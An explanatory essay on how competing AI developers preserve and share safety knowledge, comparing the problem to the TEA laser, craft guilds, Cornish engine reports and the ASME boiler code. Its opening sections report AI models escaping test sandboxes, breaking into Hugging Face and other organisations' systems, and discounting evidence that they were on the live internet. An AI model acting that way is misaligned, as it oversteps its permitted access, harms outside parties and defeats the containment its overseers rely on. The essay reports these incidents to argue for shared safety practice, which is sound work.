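# Professional codes and shared safety knowledge across competing AI developers

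## What safety knowledge consists of and how it is lost

AI safety knowledge is what practitioners know about how AI systems fail, how to test them and how to prevent harm, whether or not anyone has written it down. Much of it is held by staff at the frontier developers, a handful of rival companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Doctors and civil engineers qualify through a common training and owe duties that stay with them when they change jobs. People who work on AI safety come from machine learning, computer security, biology and other fields, and they have no common licence. Their employers often treat what they learn at work as a secret. Preserving safety knowledge and sharing it among rivals is a recent problem in AI, though other industries have long faced it.

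Safety staff do several jobs. Some measure what a new model could do if misused or acting on its own. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did this work, assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Others work on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, and still others build the filters and monitoring that stop customers from misusing a model. Outside groups do part of the testing. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates models and investigates incidents, and the firm Irregular builds test environments for Anthropic.

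### Four kinds of safety knowledge

The events of summer 2026 include an example of each kind. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three real organisations.

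Some safety knowledge consists of facts about threats and weaknesses. For instance, Anthropic's investigators found that Claude tended to discount evidence that it was on the live internet, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Such a fact can be stated in a sentence, and another developer can start looking for the same tendency the day it learns of it.

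Methods of testing and training take longer to hand over. In a "capture the flag" test, the method involved in the Anthropic incidents, testers hide secret information on another machine and tell the model to break in and fetch it. Anyone running such a test has to build the environment, write the instructions, decide what counts as success and read the records afterwards.

A lesson from an incident includes both an account of what went wrong and a change in practice. For example, Anthropic concluded that it should have checked every path to the internet before the tests began and watched the logs while the tests ran.

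Safety knowledge also includes negative results, meaning what people tried without success. Anthropic's search covered 141,006 test runs and still missed a set of sessions; a fourth incident, dating from January, came to light only in August. A rival planning a similar search would want to know which sessions the search missed and why. Negative results are probably the knowledge least likely to leave a company, since a failed method gives the company nothing to sell and little to boast about, though Anthropic did disclose this one.

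### Tacit knowledge and codification

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, could not write down how they do it. Codification means turning what practitioners know into written methods, data, tests or rules that others can use. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) examined how much knowledge writing can convey by following one piece of laboratory equipment from its inventors to the people who wanted to copy it.

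The equipment was the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked at each for the names of others. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched citations, but found no more. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain. He could tell clearly whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked.

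Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had brought in someone who knew how to build one.

Part of the trouble was that the laser builders did not know which of their own habits mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A visitor to a successful laboratory would see a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, held on a metal frame close to the top electrode, and would go home and build a similar frame. Someone working only from the circuit diagram, which was correct but did not give wire lengths, would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would fail because the connecting lead was too long.

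Rivalry accounted for much of the rest. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article proves its authors did the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British laboratories let visitors in and answered their questions, but some volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances it believed necessary. Another British laboratory had already filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that this failure to talk wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Even when he gave laboratories one another's names, they arranged no new contacts. The only laboratory that helped the others generally was a government defence laboratory, which he called Grimbledon. He thought it did so because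 it was so far ahead of the universities that it had nothing to fear from them.

This evidence comes from only seven laboratories and one device, and Collins did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible. Some written accounts were also much better than others. One later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. The American university group that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the material of its electrodes after the call. The laser was not an isolated case. Western physicists did not repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away, until 1999, about twenty years after the originals. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

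The Anthropic incidents suggest that written instructions can also miss safety knowledge in software, even though programs can be copied exactly. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment did have it, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The problem was an unstated assumption rather than a manual skill, but the instructions failed to capture it, much as the circuit diagram failed to capture what the laser builders needed to know.

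### Skills that decay

A place that has unwritten skill can also lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who started again would have to partly reinvent them, even with the surviving documents.

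Their evidence, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, includes interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By these accounts, a newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Younger designers were in effect apprentices, who learned judgement by taking their results to older designers for review. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". One estimate for the late 1980s was that the United States had about fifty good designers.

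MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which gave the people testifying a reason to insist that their judgement needs constant practice. They also concede that newcomers can bring skills from neighbouring fields, and that these newcomers know from earlier successes how hard the task is. The worry about lost practice persisted, and a decade later Gusterson (2005) described weapons laboratories trying to train new scientists to look after devices they could not test.

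AI developers are still practising, so the more immediate risk to their knowledge may be that AI does the work juniors used to learn from. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, a 2026 paper on software developers, warns that this is making tacit knowledge harder to pass on. It recommends writing more of that knowledge down, since the next developer can also learn from notes written to instruct an AI agent.

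### How knowledge is lost between firms

The most ordinary cause of loss is that nobody writes the knowledge down. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, draws on earlier research to argue that most tacit knowledge goes unshared without anyone meaning to hide it. People are too busy to explain what they know, and remote workers have fewer of the casual conversations in which people used to share it.

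Developers also withhold safety knowledge deliberately. According to CNA, until Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites. Staff who share information on their own judgement take a risk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni, who had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The researchers maintained in a letter, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI cited violations of clear policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to raising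 safety concerns. The company gave few specifics, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, safety staff elsewhere now have a reason to share less when they are unsure what is allowed.

Firms also lose safety knowledge when people leave. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*), and Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). When such people go, the firm keeps their written reports but loses their sense of which results to distrust. The field keeps that knowledge if they join a rival, but not if they leave the field.

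Breaking up a team may do similar damage even when nobody resigns. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, but Constantin notes that nobody disputes that separate leaders now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Taber's (2013) review, a later book by Collins argues that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to groups, not individuals. If so, a reorganisation can destroy knowledge even if every employee stays. There is no public evidence that this happened at OpenAI. Even before the change, however, knowledge had not always spread within the company. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that one internal team saw warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July.

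All of this leaves companies free to repeat mistakes that a rival has already made. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The failures differed, since OpenAI's models broke through a barrier and Claude went out by a path that someone had left open. Even so, a rival's disclosure led Anthropic to find within days what its own checks had missed for months. Anthropic could hardly have warned OpenAI first, because it had not noticed its own January incident, which came four months before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company depends on open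 publication, so he would be expected to think so, but the sequence of events supports him.

### Codes, standards and commitments

Three kinds of document can help preserve some of this knowledge when an employee resigns or share it between companies. A professional code sets out duties that bind members of an occupation, whoever employs them. A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to build, test or report something. A company commitment is a promise that binds the firm that makes it.

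Suppose an engineer at one developer finds a flaw in a test of dangerous skills. The program that runs the test cuts the model off after ten minutes and records a failure, but the model completes many of the tasks when given an hour. The developer has therefore been reporting the model as safer than it is, and rivals that use the same program are probably doing the same with their own models.

A professional code would oblige the engineer to report the flaw and to refuse to sign a result she knows is wrong, even close to a launch. She would have the same duty in her next job. But codes state general duties, so her successor would learn nothing about time limits from reading one. A code also may not settle whether she can warn a friend at a rival company if her employment contract forbids it.

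A technical standard turns the discovery into a rule that testers must state the time limit beside every result and rerun a sample of the failed tasks without it. Testers at any company that adopts the standard can follow the rule, even if they never heard of the original flaw. But someone must first tell the drafters about the flaw, and rivals must agree on the wording, which takes time. Testers will not find the next flaw by following this rule, and those who do not know the reason for it may apply it mechanically.

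Under a company commitment, the firm funds the repair and allows time for it. Developers publish many of their commitments in safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and the safeguards each result requires. If the company has promised sound tests before every release, its managers must pay for the reruns and perhaps delay the model. If it has also promised to share safety findings, it might warn its rivals in confidence. But the company can rewrite its own promises, and loosely worded ones may require very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for sharing information with peers and governments, because the framework did not specify what the company would share or when. With wording that vague, a company could keep the ten-minute flaw to itself without breaking a promise.

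The engineer had suspected the flaw before she could prove it, because too many of the failed runs stopped halfway through a sensible plan. She could put that clue in a memo, but the habit of noticing such things is harder to write down. A colleague would more likely learn it by reading failed runs beside her.

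## Guilds and Cornish mines: sharing among rivals before 1850

For most of European history, people learned skilled work by doing it beside someone more experienced. Craft guilds supervised much of this training from about 1100, and in some countries until the nineteenth century. A craft guild was a local association of masters in one trade, such as weaving or glassmaking, and the town or state usually gave its members the sole right to practise that trade. The masters competed for customers and workers, but they kept common rules on who could learn the trade and on what terms. Historians disagree about whether these rules served mainly to pass on skill or to keep competitors out.

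### How guilds trained craftsmen

Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, describes the usual stages of guild training. A boy first worked for a master as an apprentice for a fixed number of years, with little or no pay. Many guilds then required him to work for other masters by the day, as a journeyman, and often to travel from town to town. To become a master, he might have to pass an examination or make a "masterpiece", a piece of work for the guild to judge. Apprenticeships commonly lasted three or four years on the Continent, while English law set seven, according to de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2017), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*. Much of the skill was tacit, and apprentices learned it by watching, copying and trying things out.

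Teaching took a master's time, and apprentices spoiled materials. The master recovered these costs late in the apprenticeship, when the boy could do useful work but still earned less than the market wage. That gave the apprentice a reason to leave early, and a rival master with no training costs to recover could afford to pay him more. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that guilds existed mainly to solve this problem. Several employers in the trade could use the same skills, so without some check on poaching, masters would have trained too few people.

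In Epstein's account, guilds enforced the apprenticeship bargain with penalties, blackballing and boycotts. Masters also charged an entry fee, raised wages over the term and promised a payment at the end, so an apprentice who left early lost money. Apprentices needed protection too, since a master could use them as cheap labour and dismiss them before teaching them much. Guilds made rules against this, and if a master died they placed his apprentice with another master.

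Journeymen carried techniques between towns, and masters moved as well. In 1742, fewer than a quarter of Vienna's roughly 4,000 master craftsmen had been born in the city. Some craftsmen shared their knowledge deliberately. In 1459 masons from across Central Europe met at Regensburg and agreed that nobody should teach the craft for money, which Epstein took to mean that they should share technical information freely. More often, guilds wanted to keep discoveries among their members. London apprentices swore to keep their masters' secrets, and several towns banned craftsmen from leaving, with little success. A glassmaker from Murano, near Venice, moved to England in the 1630s for five to ten times his earnings at home. Epstein concluded that guilds spread new techniques largely unintentionally, because their training made people employable elsewhere.

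### Ogilvie's reply

Epstein later restated his case, and Ogilvie, in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, answered that much guild training was unnecessary. Her main evidence came from weavers of worsted, a light woollen cloth, in the German state of Württemberg. Their guild required a total of six years as an apprentice and journeyman, but it let masters' widows carry on the craft. A fifth of the widows who did had been married to a master for less than six years. Epstein objected that these women could have learned informally. Ogilvie replied that this was her point, since they had learned the work without a guild apprenticeship. She also noted that trades such as scythe-making had guilds in some parts of Europe and none in others, though the work required the same skills.

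Ogilvie's figures show that some guilds did not insist on training for everyone they admitted, as they should have if they cared mainly about skill. In the mid-eighteenth century, less than half of the Paris goldsmiths' new masters had served a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' children who had not served one, and a quarter came in through special "privileges", which well-off entrants could buy. Among the ribbon-makers of Rouen, less than a tenth of masters had served a guild apprenticeship. The University of Cambridge's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* puts the share of Italian guilds with no training requirements at 60 per cent. Entry could also be very expensive. In the sixteenth century, the Paris grocers charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Ogilvie concluded that entry rules protected members' incomes, and that guilds wrote training into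 their charters partly because it made those rules easier to defend in public.

Her evidence is strong against the claim that training needed guilds. It is weaker against the claims that apprenticeship was useful and that poaching was a real problem, because private contracts and courts could also deal with poaching. Many London apprentices left before their seven years were up, and masters protected themselves by taking a payment from the parents at the start. Epstein showed that guilds were often too weak to act as effective monopolies. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. But that figure also weakens his case, since a guild could hardly enforce training rules on masters who had never joined. De la Croix and colleagues found studies supporting each side and thought that guilds varied too much between centuries, towns and trades for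 a single verdict. They also noted that technology advanced fastest after 1600 in Britain and the Netherlands, where guilds were relatively weak, though they did not treat this as proof that guilds held it back.

### Families, clans, guilds and markets

De la Croix and colleagues also built a mathematical model to compare ways of organising who learns from whom. In the model, a young craftsman cannot tell how good a master is until he has worked for him. He learns from one or more masters, keeps the best method he has seen, and may improve on it with his own idea. Good methods spread faster when each apprentice sees a wider range of them. But teaching takes effort. A master benefits from an apprentice's labour whether or not he teaches him, so parents will send a son to a stranger only if someone can punish a master who fails to teach.

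Where nobody outside the household can do this, fathers teach their own sons. They care about their sons and teach them properly, but a good method never reaches another family, so each family's skill improves only as fast as it has new ideas of its own.

A clan, or extended family, can punish members who cheat, so a boy can learn from his uncles as well as his father. But his father and uncles all learned much the same things from the same older relatives, so unless one of them has had an idea of his own, learning from all of them is no better than learning from one.

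A guild can discipline masters, so an apprentice can learn methods from masters outside his family. Its members can also agree to keep training scarce and expensive. In a market, courts enforce training contracts and the state stops masters from colluding, so apprentices learn from more masters and knowledge grows faster than in families or clans. In the model, guilds therefore spread knowledge faster than clans, the alternative where the state is weak, but more slowly than markets, which need courts that work well.

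De la Croix and colleagues use this to explain why Western Europe pulled ahead of China, India and the Middle East, where they think clans did most of the training. They cite an estimate that 7 to 28 per cent of apprentices in seventeenth-century London trained with relatives. The Rouen ribbon-makers don't fit this account well, because more than half of the masters there were masters' sons who had served no apprenticeship. Their guild probably shared much of the clans' weakness. The model is also simplified, as De la Croix and colleagues acknowledge. Most real apprentices completed only one full apprenticeship and encountered other methods later, as journeymen. Still, the reasoning about clans applies to modern firms. An AI developer would gain less from a large safety staff who had all learned from the same few colleagues than from one that included people hired from its rivals.

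### Cornish mines and the Watt patent

Guilds shared the work of training but tried to keep discoveries secret. In 1811 the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, began to publish how well each of their steam engines worked. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes this in detail.

The mines flooded, and steam engines pumped them dry. Coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive, so mine owners cared how much an engine burned. The early engines, which Thomas Newcomen developed in 1712, wasted fuel because they heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser that avoided much of this waste. He and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. They charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen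 engine.

Mine owners welcomed these terms at first but came to resent them. The largest payments were for the winter months, when the mines had the most water to pump and produced the least, and owners learned what they owed only afterwards. Boulton and Watt also refused to license the patent to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve the engine. One of these engineers, Jonathan Hornblower, had built an engine in 1781 that used the same steam in two cylinders, and Boulton and Watt obstructed his work on it. Some owners installed unlicensed engines and challenged the patent in court. Boulton and Watt won in 1799, a year before the patent expired, and then received no more orders from Cornwall.

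The end of the patent did not by itself lead to better engines. Owners were content to stop paying Boulton and Watt, and for about ten years they neglected maintenance and improvement.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

In 1811 a group of mine captains, as the managers were called, started a monthly journal that gave the main technical features, operating methods and performance of each engine, including those that performed poorly. Joel Lean, a respected captain, compiled it, and it became known as Lean's Engine Reporter. His family kept it going until 1904. The captains wanted engineers to find and copy the best methods, and also to compete with one another.

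The reports measured performance by "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. An engine that raised 60,000 pounds of water 500 feet on one bushel had a duty of 30 million (60,000 × 500). An engine with a duty of 60 million would do the same work on half a bushel.

Nuvolari's figures for duty, some of which come from an 1844 treatise by the engineer William Pole, show how far the engines improved.

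| Engine | Duty (millions) | Bushels needed to raise 60,000 lb by 500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.45 | 3.2 |
| Watt's early pumping engines | 18 | 1.7 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 | 1.2 |
| Cornish average, about 1821 | 28 | 1.1 |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1821 | 47 | 0.6 |
| Cornish average, early 1840s | over 50 | under 0.6 |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 | under 0.3 |

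Nuvolari takes a bushel of coal as 84 pounds, but sources differ on its weight. If one engineer's bushel was a tenth heavier than another's, his engine's reported duty would be a tenth higher even if the two engines were equally efficient. Small differences in duty between sources therefore mean little, but differences in the bushel could not explain why duty doubled in about twenty years.

Most of the saving came from using steam at higher pressure and cutting off the supply early in the stroke, so the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. Richard Trevithick built the first engine of this "Cornish" type in 1812 and left others free to copy it. Later engineers enlarged the boilers, reduced heat loss and improved the pumps. Pole found the changes so gradual that he could rarely tell who had made them.

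### Why owners and engineers agreed to publish

The investors in a Cornish mine, called adventurers, usually divided it into 64 shares, and many of them held shares in several mines. An adventurer with a stake in three mines gained if the engine at one became a model for the other two. Cheaper pumping also raised the value of ore throughout the district. The owners of neighbouring mines had also long cooperated on drainage.

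Engineers had their own reason to take part. Mine captains hired them one engine at a time, so each needed a good reputation to win the next job. Rivals could copy an engine with a high duty, but its designer still got the credit. John Taylor, a leading mine owner, wrote in 1830 that nobody who had improved the engines since Boulton and Watt had made money from it, so it was only fair that they get credit for their skill.

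Duty made such comparisons simple. It put engines of different designs on one scale, so a captain could see whose engine did best without understanding why. It measured the cost that owners most wanted to cut, but left out breakdowns and the cost of building an engine.

Memories of the Watt patent also made mine owners wary of paying for inventions. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, describes how Arthur Woolf returned to Cornwall in 1812 with a patented engine and asked for a share of the fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had done. Most owners waited until his patent expired in 1818 to buy one. Woolf did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

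Nuvolari also points to a fall in Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents, from 9.38 per cent up to 1812 to 0.89 per cent between 1813 and 1852. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share fell mainly as a result of growth in patenting elsewhere. The British total rose from 128 patents to 1,007. By Nuvolari's count, which includes the patents Woolf took out in London, the number of Cornish patents fell only from 12 to 9, and the second period was much shorter. Cornish engineers continued to take out patents but had little part in the national increase, even though they led the country in pumping engines.

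### Did publication cause the gains?

Nuvolari credits the sharing of information with markedly speeding up progress, and the timing supports him. Watt's patent expired in 1800, but duty began to rise steadily only after the reports started, so the freedom to copy Watt was not enough. Engineers had no sound theory of why high-pressure steam saved fuel, and changing one part of an engine often meant adjusting others. The engines ran day and night, and some faults showed only after long use. No engineer could try every variation himself, so the monthly reports would have helped by showing him how other people's variations were performing.

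However, other things changed at about the same time. Trevithick built his engine within about a year of the first report, and it would probably have saved coal even if nobody had published anything. Copper mining was also expanding, so owners were buying new engines and could try improvements with each purchase. After the 1850s the industry shrank and average duty slowly fell, although the Leans were still publishing. Nuvolari's series has figures for only seven years between 1769 and 1792, then none until the reports begin in 1811, so it cannot show how far performance slipped in the slack years or exactly when it recovered.

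Lancashire is an imperfect comparison. It had no such journal, and its manufacturers kept Watt's low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s. But the engineer John Farey complained that the northern manufacturing districts were apathetic about fuel, so manufacturers there might have ignored a journal if they'd had one.

Some engineers outside Cornwall knew the Cornish figures but refused to believe them. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, using a theory of heat that physicists later abandoned. The best Cornish engines had passed that level by about 1821. In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, called the figures "gross exaggerations". Cornish engineers worked in a small district and could visit an engine if they doubted its figures. The reports were probably useful partly because engineers could use them to choose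 which engines to visit. The British laser builders similarly learned from a visit what they could not learn from a circuit diagram.

The reports very likely sped up improvement in Cornwall, since they gave engineers evidence none could have gathered alone. But nobody can say how much of the doubling in duty was due to the reports and how much to Trevithick's design and the copper boom.

### Blast furnaces in Cleveland

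Nuvolari took his explanation from the economic historian Robert Allen, who coined the term "collective invention" in 1983. In collective invention, rival firms freely share the design and performance of their equipment, so that each can build on what the others have learned. Allen's example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. When a new blast furnace design lowered a firm's costs, competitors and possible newcomers could learn the details, and the next firm to build went a little further in the same direction. Furnaces grew taller and the air blown into them grew hotter, and both changes saved fuel.

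Cleveland's ironmasters did this without a monthly table. They shared information through papers at engineering societies, technical journals, visits to plants and conversation. In other ways the district was like Cornwall. Firms hired engineers for one job at a time, theory was little help with design, and better furnaces raised the value of the local iron mines. The economist Eric von Hippel later questioned whether the ironmasters were giving information away rather than trading it.

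A group in Manchester tried to copy the Cornish reports more directly, this time with safety as one of its aims. After a boiler explosion at Stockport in 1851, the engineer William Fairbairn called for an association that would keep registers of the safety and duty of boilers, citing the good results in Cornwall. The Manchester Steam Users' Association began work in 1855. Members could read all of its results, but the reports identified each firm by number and named it only with its consent. According to Nuvolari, the association attracted only a small portion of steam users. Anonymity presumably made it easier for firms to admit to a dangerous boiler, but it also prevented them from building a reputation for having good boilers.

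## How engineers came to owe duties to the public, 1880–1980

The Manchester association inspected boilers but did not pay for the damage when one blew up. Insurance companies soon did both, and in the United States they gathered much of what engineers knew about why boilers failed. In 1880, American engineers had no common written duty to the public. By 1980, engineers at competing firms shared technical standards for products such as boilers, as well as codes of ethics that put public safety ahead of an employer's wishes.

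### Insurers and exploding boilers

More than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A group of machine builders founded ASME in 1880, mainly to exchange technical information. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, with the usual pressure rising from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

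In the late 1850s, a club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, decided that better materials, better design and regular inspection would prevent boiler explosions, which many owners treated as acts of God. Some of its members founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. By the company's account, it offered insurance chiefly to give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected.

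Frank Fitch described steam boiler insurance to other insurers in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, in about 1916. In the early years, the owner of a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at a pressure of 80 pounds, and up to $60 at higher pressures. Inspection took about half of all premium income, but it paid for itself, since spending less on inspectors tended to lead to larger losses. Fitch reported that inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects between 1906 and 1915 and judged more than a tenth of them dangerous.

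An insurer's inspectors saw the boilers of many competing firms, so they could spot patterns that no single owner would notice. Hartford published lists of explosions and defects in its journal, The Locomotive. In 1888 it also wrote specifications for building boilers, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them a year later. But nobody had to follow them, and many boilers were uninsured.

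### The boiler code of 1914

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The next year another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Ohio passed its own law in 1911.

Separate state laws were a nuisance for firms that sold boilers across the country. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes C. E. Gorton, who campaigned for uniform laws, as saying he had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it to satisfy the various states.

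Edward Meier, ASME's president and the head of a boiler company, proposed a single code in 1911. John Stevens, who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee that wrote it. The other members were an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler makers and a mechanical engineer. Between them they knew how boilers were failing, what steel could bear and what makers could build at a reasonable price.

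ASME published the first edition of its boiler code, dated 1914, early in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. It contained rules for building stationary boilers and for the pressure at which owners could run them. The safe pressure depends on how the boiler is built. A drum with a radius of 30 inches and half-inch walls, made of steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, would burst at roughly 917 pounds per square inch (55,000 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or less if the riveted seams were weaker than the plate. The safe working pressure is some fraction of the bursting pressure, so an inspector needs to know the steel, the thickness and the seams as well as the reading on the pressure gauge.

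Some boiler makers opposed limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of dealing underhandedly and trying to sabotage his company. His suspicion was understandable because other boiler makers sat on the committee.

ASME could not enforce the code, so it depended on states to write it into law. In December 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six of his counterparts formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to apply the code the same way everywhere. Myers wanted "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", as the National Board recounts. Makers could register a boiler with the board and file a report on its construction, and the board commissioned qualified inspectors. The board also gained a seat on ASME's committee, so inspectors could tell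 the code's writers what was going wrong. By 1924 it had 338 commissioned inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

Today 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code, according to ASME. More than 800 volunteers maintain the code, which has grown to 28 books. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Accepted engineering practice and approved standards* adopts a named edition and makes following it prima facie evidence of accepted practice. Anyone who claims that a boiler built to the code was badly engineered therefore has to prove it, which gives makers another reason to comply.

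### What happened to explosions

Boilers became far less deadly. In 1880, Hartford recorded 170 boiler explosions in the United States, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Between 1992 and 2001, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America, according to ACHR News. The average of just under 13 deaths a year was about a twentieth of the 1880 toll, although the population had grown more than fivefold.

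These figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to the code. The early counts are rough, and ASME gives 159 explosions for 1880 while Hartford found 170. More importantly, two figures more than a century apart do not show when deaths fell. Steel had begun to replace wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and makers introduced welded drums and reliable flame controls in the 1930s. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost fifty years before the code appeared. Human error was the main cause of accidents in the 1990s. This may have been because the code had dealt with many of the faults in design and construction, but safer technology could have had the same effect.

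The evidence is more direct for railway locomotives, which federal inspectors oversaw from 1912. *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007) used accident and inspection records to check the inspectors' claims of success. It found that inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, though at high cost, and that safety stopped improving after 1932. This supports the view that compulsory inspection helped, but it is little evidence of what a written code could have done without inspectors.

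### From loyalty to public safety

The boiler code covered how to build a safe drum, but not what an engineer should do if his employer ordered a cheaper, less safe one. The engineering societies dealt with such conflicts in their codes of ethics, which at first mostly favoured the employer.

In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their "first professional obligation". ASME adopted almost the same code in 1914. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) notes that critics soon objected that, under the code, the engineer's only duty to the public was to educate it. Members did have a duty to try to remedy dangerous defects, but the code directed them to report such defects to the client or employer and mentioned no one else.

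The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted six rules in 1914, almost copying those of its London counterpart, according to *New Look at the Code of Ethics*. A member had to serve clients as a "faithful agent or trustee". Most of the other rules protected engineers from one another. A member could not undercut a colleague's fee, or review a colleague's work for the same client without his knowledge or consent unless the colleague had left the job. The rules did not mention the public. According to ASCE (2007), the society treated an engineer's duty to the public as a matter of personal honour.

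The early codes also limited what engineers could tell one another. The electrical engineers' code encouraged members to exchange "general information and experience", but called it improper to publish an employer's data without permission. For example, an engineer could share a general lesson about insulation but would need permission to publish the employer's test results behind it.

Changing jobs made this harder. Luegenbiehl and Davis leave students to debate the case of a chemical engineer who moves to a rival animal-feed company. A process she developed for her old employer would best solve a problem at the new company, but her old employer probably considers it a trade secret. She cannot ask the old firm without hinting at her new employer's plans, and she can tell her new boss very little.

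The American Association of Engineers, which hoped to unite all engineers in one body, declared in 1924 that duty to the public welfare was "paramount to all other obligations". The declaration had little effect. In 1947 all eight major engineering societies accepted a joint code from the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a coordinating body, but several also kept their own codes and gradually went back to relying on them. Many codes still required only "due regard" or "proper regard" for the public, according to an encyclopedia article, *Engineering Ethics*.

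Engineers' duties to the public changed in the mid-1970s. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted a duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" in 1976, and the Engineers' Council for Professional Development approved nearly identical wording in 1977. Almost all the societies made this their first rule. Scandals had damaged public confidence in engineers, and according to ASCE (2011), the government was also forcing societies to reopen their codes. In 1975 the Justice Department told ASCE it planned to sue over rules that restricted competition. ASCE dropped its ban on undercutting fees, and in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' similar bidding rule.

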